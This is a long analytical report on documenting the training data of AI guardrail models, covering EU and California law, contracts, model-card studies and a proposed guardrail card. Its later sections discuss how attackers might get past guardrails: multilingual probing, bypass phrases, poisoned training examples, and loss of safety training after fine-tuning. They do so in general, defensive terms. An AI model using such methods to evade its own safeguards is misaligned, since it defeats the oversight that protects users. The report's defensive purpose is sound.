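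Suppose a software company sells employers a recruitment assistant that uses a guardrail to screen applicants' messages. Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm. If this guardrail does the same, the assistant could cut off applicants who mention a disability. The employer should be able to learn of this from the instructions, but they describe the whole assistant, and the software company can report the guardrail's error rate on such messages only if it has measured the rate or received it from the guardrail's maker.

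Article 25(4) gives the software company a way to get that information. According to the European Commission's page *Article 25*, a supplier of an AI model or other component must have a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This could include facts about the guardrail's training data, because Article 10 requires high-risk systems that involve training to use datasets that meet quality criteria. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine.

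The supplier has no such duty if it offers the component to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the maker of an open guardrail is exempt from Article 25(4) only if the guardrail is not classified as one. In that case, the software company must still meet its own obligations and will have to rely on public documents and its own tests.

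Article 25 imposes another duty to disclose when a company changes the purpose of an existing AI system and so makes it high-risk. That company becomes the new provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". An employer who adapted a general moderation service to score job applicants could come under this rule. But the original provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

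None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing a guardrail is a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

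An earlier deadline concerns guardrails more directly. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans companies from marketing AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital, which explains the law but does not create separate duties, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content classification among the possible safeguards. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

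A provider whose image generator relies on a guardrail for this purpose therefore needs evidence that the guardrail works. Test results can supply that evidence, and the ban does not require a record of the guardrail's training. If the guardrail's maker publishes no suitable results, the provider has to run its own tests.

### California's AB 2013

A California law requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. *AB 2013*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a system for public use. The law defines generative AI as AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text or images, that emulates its training data.

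A classifier that returns only scores does not fit this definition, but a guardrail that writes out its reasoning, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, probably does. Llama Guard is a less clear case, since it generates text, but only a verdict and category codes. An earlier version of the bill may have covered classifiers too, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee described that version's exemptions as applying to any "AI system or service".

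The final statute exempts generative systems whose "sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). It uses the definition of "security and integrity" in California's consumer privacy law, which covers detecting security incidents, resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, and ensuring people's physical safety.

A guardrail that only detects attacks on an AI system has a good claim to this exemption. The claim is weaker for a general guardrail because of the word "sole". Llama Guard 4 flags violent crimes, which fit the definition fairly well, but it also flags specialised financial, medical and legal advice. Giving such advice is often lawful and has nothing to do with security. A guardrail that blocks swearing has the same problem. But a maker could argue that all the categories serve the single purpose of protecting a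 service from misuse. The wording allows both readings, so it isn't safe to assume that all guardrails are exempt or that none are.

Many commercial guardrails may fall outside the law for another reason. LexBlog's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills* (2024) notes that the law covers systems "publicly available to Californians", which might exclude models sold only to businesses. A guardrail that anyone can download is harder to exclude on this ground.

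The law refers to the data behind a "system or service" instead of a single model. If a guardrail is part of a public chatbot service, the chatbot's developer may therefore have to describe the guardrail's data too. A developer who bought the guardrail from another company might not have that information.

Deployers who fine-tune a guardrail could have duties of their own. Conventus Law points out that AB 2013 sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial modification", so a company far below the EU's one-third threshold could still count as a developer in California if its guardrail is generative and available to the public.

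The required summary covers twelve items. According to the text on ETO AGORA's page *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, these include when the developer collected the data, when it first used them and whether it used synthetic data. The dates could help a deployer judge a benchmark score. If the developer finished collecting and writing its training examples before a test set became public, the examples are unlikely to contain copies of the test items, unless the test set reuses older material. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and a broad range of dates would be of little use for this check.

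### What a summary can tell a deployer

Early summaries have been vague, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). Orr's example is the summary OpenAI published under AB 2013, which lists publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people, and user data.

A deployer could learn only the general kinds of source for a guardrail's data from Orr's description, and that some of the data is synthetic. OpenAI gives much the same list in its developer sheet on the moderation model, so a deployer who has read the sheet would learn little more from Orr.

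Orr finds no way to compare how the data might affect different populations, which a deployer would want to know before using a guardrail for Spanish speakers or disabled applicants. He also considers the labelling and selection of such data practically undisclosed, so a deployer could not tell from the summary whether labellers treated a question about a medicine's maximum safe dose as harmful. A list of broad source types does not show whether a particular test set was in the training data.

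Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem. He argues that listing what a dataset contains does not explain why its creators chose it or give people a way to challenge the choice. For example, companies that train large models use programs to collect web pages, but the public does not know what determines which pages these programs collect first. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards presents improvised decisions as a tidy story, so readers cannot see where the creators might have chosen differently.

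For guardrails, the argument is strongest when applied to labels. Granite Guardian's annotators applied a "common-sense" test that helped determine what the model learned to flag, and a count of labelled items would not reveal that test. A deployer handling an appeal may find the labelling instructions more useful than a full list of sources.

Orr is less convincing on the value of more detail about composition, at least for deployers. He is mainly concerned with accountability to the public, including people whose work or personal information is in the data, while a deployer often just wants to know where to test. A single figure, such as the small non-English share that Markov and colleagues reported, is useful for that even without an explanation for why it was so low.

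This is close to the original rationale for AB 2013, quoted by Perkins Coie, that information about training data should help people compare systems and guard against their shortcomings. The categories Orr describes in OpenAI's summary are too broad to test this rationale, so the summary does not show that it is mistaken. Summaries that gave dataset names, dates and the share of data in each language would be a fairer test, and WildGuard's public training set shows that at least some makers can provide much more.

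xAI is also challenging the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. Conventus Law notes that the law has no exemption for trade secrets. Orr reports that a federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that the company is appealing.

### What a deployer can ask for in a contract

Where no statute applies, a deployer can still ask for disclosure in its contract with the maker. Article 25 of the AI Act is a useful starting point for drafting one, even for an ordinary help desk. The deployer can ask for what the Act requires when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The European Commission also notes that the EU's AI Office may publish free template terms for contracts with suppliers to high-risk systems,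 which other deployers could adapt.

Some requests would be easy for the maker to meet. A deployer could ask whether the training data included ToxicChat or BeaverTails, the public datasets it plans to use for comparison. The maker can answer yes or no without publishing its data. If the contract includes the answer as a warranty and the answer is false, the deployer has a claim against the maker.

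The labelling instructions are more sensitive, but the maker could share them under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should let the deployer pass on what its own customers need. Otherwise, a company that later builds the guardrail into a high-risk system could be bound to keep secret information that belongs in its instructions for use.

For a hosted guardrail, the contract should also cover changes after the sale. The deployer can ask for notice before each update, a list of the categories and languages affected, and enough time to run the old and new versions side by side. A large customer might be able to negotiate notice of smaller changes, or more than the six months' notice OpenAI normally gives before retiring a model.

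A small company that signs up for a free moderation service usually has to accept the standard terms. Deployers who download Llama Guard 4 get it "as is" under Meta's licence. They could pay a hosting company to run it and promise not to change the version, but the host may know no more about the training data than they do. Even a cooperative maker may lack some of the facts. The Allen Institute for AI made WildGuard, for instance, but cannot supply the training record of GPT-4, which labelled much of WildGuard's data.

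Deployers have the most influence before they sign a contract, especially if two guardrails have similar test results. They can send both makers the same short list of questions and count a clear answer in a maker's favour. Once a deployer has built its thresholds and review process around one guardrail, the maker is much less likely to lose the customer by refusing to answer.

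## What should the documentation contain, and what speaks against publishing it?

Several research teams have published templates that could help a deployer decide which questions to send a maker, although they wrote most of them for general AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Columbia Convening's comparison template covers content filters but has no column for the origin of the training data.

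### What existing model cards leave out

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% named a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

To measure how thoroughly the cards covered safety, the researchers counted keywords from 12 risk categories defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in this count, and its developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

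A deployer therefore can't assume that a widely used model is well documented. But the sample contains only popular models, so it can't show whether they are better documented than obscure ones. They probably are, since most models in the broader survey by Liang and colleagues had no card.

Keyword counts are also a rough measure of depth. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts as covering those risks. This category had the second-highest total, but many of its 256 models may have been counted for this reason. The list for privacy includes words that begin with "sensitiv", which would match a note that a model is case-sensitive.

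Chae and colleagues also find, without giving a figure, that developers rarely disclose in a standard form which other models influenced their own, for example by generating training data or scoring answers. This finding matters more for guardrails than the previous one, because users cannot tell whether a model's criteria for harm come from its developer or from an earlier model. The same problem arises when one model labels the training data for a guardrail, as GPT-4 did for WildGuard.

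### A study that seems to disagree

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about training data. They compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. All ten met the requirement to explain the "quality of training/evaluation data, process, and results", and the researchers describe such information as consistently available.

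The sample explains part of the difference. It consisted of five cards drawn at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. It was also very small. Even if the ten cards were a random sample of all cards, the true share that met the requirement could be as low as 74%, because at that share all ten would still meet it about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

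A fuller explanation is that the requirement is worded to cover the data, training settings and test results together, so a developer can apparently meet it without explaining where the data came from. A separate requirement covers where, how and when the developers obtained and processed the training data. None of the ten cards met it, though five provided training or evaluation data. One researcher did most of the classification, and another might have judged some cards differently, but a result of none out of ten leaves little doubt about these cards.

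The study's detailed findings are consistent with those of the studies that found gaps. A guardrail's maker could meet the broad requirement with a table of F1 scores, which would not let a deployer check for contamination.

### The Safety Card and its section on lineage

Chae and colleagues propose a template called the Safety Card to fill some of these gaps. In the section on lineage, developers name the base model and its exact version. They then list every other model that shaped the new one, including models whose weights they did not copy. For each, they state how it shaped the new model, such as by writing training examples or scoring outputs, and estimate what share of the training data came from it. Benchmark results are optional, because the researchers think no one can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems influenced it.

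This section would suit guardrails well. A deployer looking for a second guardrail to check the first could compare the two models' entries in minutes.

The template also lists what the developers did not test, including safety across languages. Someone monitoring a guardrail could use that list to decide which traffic to sample first.

Other parts fit guardrail models less well. Developers report how often the model refuses harmful requests, but a guardrail flags requests rather than refusing them. There are no fields for the false positive rate, the definitions of harm categories or the labelling instructions. Developers mark only whether they documented the sources of the training data fully, partly or not at all, and can add a link to more detail. A developer could therefore complete the section on lineage without revealing how much of the data is in German.

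The Safety Card is meant for models that people can download, so it doesn't cover hosted services such as OpenAI's. It also runs to several pages. Chae and colleagues don't report a trial with developers, and they say it is still an open question how to measure whether their proposals reduce misuse.

### A common set of fields

Deployers comparing guardrails need to find the same facts in each maker's documents. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, show how hard this is for AI models in general. They examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and training information under 38.

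They propose that developers fill in 20 to 30 core fields for every high-impact model, including its intended use, the types of training data and the exact names of benchmarks. Developers would also publish this information in a machine-readable format so that software could compare models.

The researchers built a similar scorecard with a maximum of 100 points. Their software searches the web for information on each item, and three language models vote on whether it is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so a deployer could easily afford to check a shortlist of guardrails this way. But the scores measure only whether information is present, so a detailed false statement would earn full marks.

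The point allocation also suits general models better than guardrails. The training dataset and its processing are worth 13 points and a model's dependencies 1 point, so a maker could disclose nothing about any of them and still get 86 points. Sycophancy, hallucination and deception together are worth 10 points, although they matter little for a guardrail that returns only scores.

### System cards and component inventories

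A guardrail is usually one part of a larger product, and a system card documents the whole product. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a system card that records the versions and thresholds of the guardrails in use. They work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software, so they have a commercial reason to favour openness. In their design, software generates a new card whenever the product changes. The software can also block a release, for example if someone has reverted to an older version of the guardrail.

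Their invented example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame medical questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives this hazard an ID number, makes the guardrail more sensitive to such questions, and records the change in a dated log. If the number of flags then jumps, staff can see from the log that the guardrail changed that day. A deployer can keep most of this record without the guardrail maker's help, but can't log a new version of a hosted guardrail if the service doesn't report it.

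The identification numbers are modeled on those that security researchers use for known software vulnerabilities. No central body issues them for AI hazards, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that each company issue its own, though they admit this could cause confusion and overlap.

People also have to agree on what counts as a hazard. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developers set for a model. On this definition, a deployer who reports that a guardrail missed a suicide threat has to know whether the maker meant the guardrail to catch such threats. Deployers therefore need full definitions of the harm categories to report faults as well as to choose a guardrail.

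The system card would link to an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a product's models with links to information about their data. If researchers discovered that a public dataset contained thousands of wrong labels, a company with 30 products could search its inventories for every guardrail trained on it. The same search would show which of its guardrails share a source such as HH-RLHF.

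However, an inventory is only as complete as the makers' disclosures. It also lists mainly names, so a deployer who finds a dataset in it still has to look elsewhere for the share of each language and the labelling rules.

Appel proposes adding security information to model cards and datasheets. Developers would report whether they had cleaned the training data of planted examples, what security tests they had run, and whether they knew of successful attacks on the dataset. This could help a deployer who worries that someone has trained a guardrail to ignore a certain phrase. Appel has not tested the proposal, but suggests a trial in which organisations document only some of their systems this way and researchers then attack both groups.

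### A short card for a guardrail

Longer documentation is not always better. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and impose unnecessary costs. They reply that readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. This is true of a bank with its own AI team but less true of a small newspaper that uses a free moderation service. A guardrail's card should therefore be short enough for such a newspaper to use.

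The card below is this report's own list of what deployers need to choose, monitor and replace a guardrail. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tried it in practice. The last column fills it in for WildGuard, using the account by Han and colleagues and one outside test. "Blank" marks information missing from the makers' account. "To check" marks a fact that a deployer should look up in the released files, ask the maker about or measure.

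| Entry | What the deployer uses it for | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and release date | Monitoring: separating a change in the guardrail from a change in traffic | WildGuard, 2024; weights available for download |
| Task, output and threshold | Choice and replacement: setting up the guardrail | Judges prompts and responses for harm and detects refusals; answers yes or no, so it has no score threshold |
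| Harm categories and rules for borderline cases | All three: comparing the rules with the deployer's own policy | 13 categories in four broad areas. To check: treatment of borderline cases |
| Training data: size, languages, kinds and dates | Choice and monitoring: deciding what to test and sample first | 86,759 items in English; about 87% synthetic, 11% written by annotators and 2% from real conversations. To check: date of the newest item |
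| Labels: who applied them, and who checked them | Monitoring: tracing errors to their cause | GPT-4 applied many of them and agreed with people on 92% of prompts and 82% of responses in a check of 500 items. Blank: accuracy of the labels on the 1,888 real prompts |
| Lineage | Monitoring and replacement: avoiding shared blind spots | Mistral 7B, GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation service, HH-RLHF, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, among others. Blank: the data behind the two OpenAI systems |
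| Public test sets in the training data | Choice: judging published scores | To check: anyone can search the training set |
| Recall and false positive rate by category and language | All three: setting expectations | F1 of 70.8 on ToxicChat. To check: both rates for each category |
| Known weak spots | Choice and monitoring: directing tests and reviews | Few real prompts in training; 41.5% accuracy on Young's novel prompts |
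| Changes since the last version | Replacement: finding what got worse | None, as this is the first version |
| Notice before updates or retirement | Replacement: time to run both versions side by side | Not needed for a downloaded copy |

Only OpenAI can fill one of the two gaps in the documentation, but the Allen Institute for AI could fill the other by checking the labels on the 1,888 real prompts. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every prompt, this would take about 31 hours of work in total.

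The same card for OpenAI's moderation model would have far more blanks, beginning with the size of the training set.

Some makers may answer only one or two questions. A deployer with users in several languages would probably gain most from knowing the share of training data in each language. A deployer comparing public scores should first ask which test sets the maker trained on.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

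A list of a guardrail's weak spots could also help people who want to get past it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for image-generating AI models in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). If developers publish which protections their models have, they help well-meaning users find well-protected models but also show offenders which models are vulnerable. The researchers consider this an open problem. Appel likewise concedes that attackers might read the proposed security section.

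Research on fine-tuning offers some evidence for secrecy. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models tended to lose more of their safety training when later training data resembled the original safety data, and they recommend keeping the safety data confidential. Their "guardrails" are the safety training inside a chat model, not separate guardrail models. The risk also arises only when someone trains the model further, which a person who only sends messages to a deployer's guardrail cannot do. Even if guardrail models showed the same effect, it would be a reason to withhold the training examples, not the share of each language in them.

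For a separate guardrail, withholding such totals probably harms deployers more than attackers. Suppose a guardrail has had little training in Thai. An attacker who doesn't know this can try the same request in ten languages within minutes, and needs only one success. A deployer needs a reliable error rate, which can take about 200 harmful examples for each category and language. But this argument is based on how much testing each side needs, and none of these papers compares attacks on documented and undocumented guardrails.

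The argument for publishing is also weaker for specific faults. Once a phrase that always gets past a guardrail becomes public, an attacker can use it immediately, while the deployer needs time to respond. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a system's design, test methods and general hazards, but sharing attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways around the defences only through trusted channels.

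Supporters of publication point to open-source software, where openness helped people find and repair flaws faster. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because programmers can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas a guardrail's maker may have to collect new examples and retrain the model. A fault that requires retraining takes longer to fix, which is a reason to wait longer before publishing its details.

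Applied to the card above, graded access could look like this:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Version, harm categories, composition and dates of the training data, lineage, test sets used in training, results by category and language |
| Deployers, under a confidentiality agreement | Thresholds, detailed labelling instructions, specific faults that the maker has not yet fixed |
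| An independent auditor | Training examples, attack prompts, agreements with data suppliers |

Under this arrangement, small deployers with no contract beyond the standard terms might see only the public part of the documentation. Anyone, including an attacker, can sign up for a free moderation service, so its maker cannot treat every user as a trusted deployer.

### Private and illegal training data

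Privacy law and ordinary decency prevent makers from publishing the messages of people who wrote about suicide or abuse, but the card needs only counts. Even a count can reveal something if the group is very small, such as three messages about self-harm in Icelandic. The maker can combine small groups before publishing.

Images of child sexual abuse raise a harder problem. According to Kale and colleagues, who mainly discuss US law, AI developers may not view such images or train on them, with limited exceptions. Developers can compare files against lists of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known images. Reporting hotlines may hold the material, but only law enforcement may generate new images to test a model, and there is no public test set.

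Deployers therefore cannot follow the usual advice to test a guardrail here, because they cannot lawfully collect such images to measure how many it misses. They depend on the maker's account of how it developed and tested the guardrail for that category. The maker can describe its method and name the authorised organisation that checked the results without publishing any images. Kale and colleagues make similar suggestions for AI models in general. They want approved institutions to have secure access for evaluation, and the law to require developers to disclose whether they filtered such material out of their training data.

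The researchers read the public cards of popular image and video generators and found evaluations concerning children in OpenAI's cards for Sora and Sora 2, but not in Google's for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1. They caution that a missing entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing.

### Trade secrets

A maker that spent months building a dataset has good reason to keep it from competitors. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed disclosure can reveal an advantage in training methods, data sources or model design. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that unique datasets deserve protection, but argue that companies keep too much secret, since most training data come from public sources. They give no figures for this claim.

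What is known about guardrails partly supports the objection that publishing would help competitors. At least three makers used prompts from HH-RLHF, which anyone can download, so naming that dataset revealed little. A competitor would learn more from the choice of examples, the instructions for generating synthetic data and the rules for labelling them. Yet IBM published its instructions for labelling and generating data, so at least one commercial maker judged that risk acceptable. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing the share of each language or the date of the newest example.

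Makers may also worry about lawsuits. Chae and colleagues point out that ordinary open-source licences do not settle who owns the rights to training data, so rights holders may still make claims. They warn that people who use the model also face this uncertainty. Naming a dataset could make legal claims more likely. This risk is real, but it differs from losing a trade secret, and it is a poor reason to keep deployers uninformed.

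### Cards that go out of date

Mamirov and colleagues observed that developers often change a model without updating its documentation. An outdated card can do more harm than a missing one if a deployer relies on it. For example, a maker might retrain a guardrail on much more Spanish text but leave the old language shares on the card. A deployer who uses those shares as the reference for a drift alarm would then get warnings about Spanish traffic that the guardrail now handles well.

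Each card should therefore apply to only one version. The Safety Card works this way, and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model is supposed to update or replace the card. For a hosted guardrail, the card should include the same dated name that the service returns with each verdict, so a deployer can match its logs to the right card.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect automation to remove most of the work of documentation. It should do well with facts already in the maker's files, such as version numbers, example counts and test scores, but it can't explain a decision that nobody wrote down. If labellers start treating questions about medicine doses as harmless, someone has to record the new rule and the reason for it.

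### Who checks the card?

Makers write their own model cards and can leave out unfavourable results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. They also argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if a model's card, use policy and licence have to agree. That is a weak safeguard, because the same company can write three consistent documents that are all misleading.

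Outside checks seem to be rare. Of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined, only one reported an audit and none reported a certificate of compliance. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest digital signatures, which let a deployer confirm who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

An auditor could check much of a guardrail's card without the maker publishing any training data. If the maker states that 5% of the training examples are in languages other than English, the auditor could test this on a random sample of 1,000 examples, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The auditor could also search the whole dataset for copies of public test items, though paraphrases would be harder to find. Relabeling a few hundred examples would show how well the labels follow the maker's instructions.

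It is much harder to confirm that the maker trained the guardrail on the data it handed over. A dishonest maker could remove embarrassing examples first. The auditor can compare the data with the maker's training logs, or retrain the guardrail from its base model and check whether it behaves the same way. Retraining would be very expensive for a large general model, but is more realistic for a guardrail fine-tuned on fewer than 100,000 examples, such as WildGuard.
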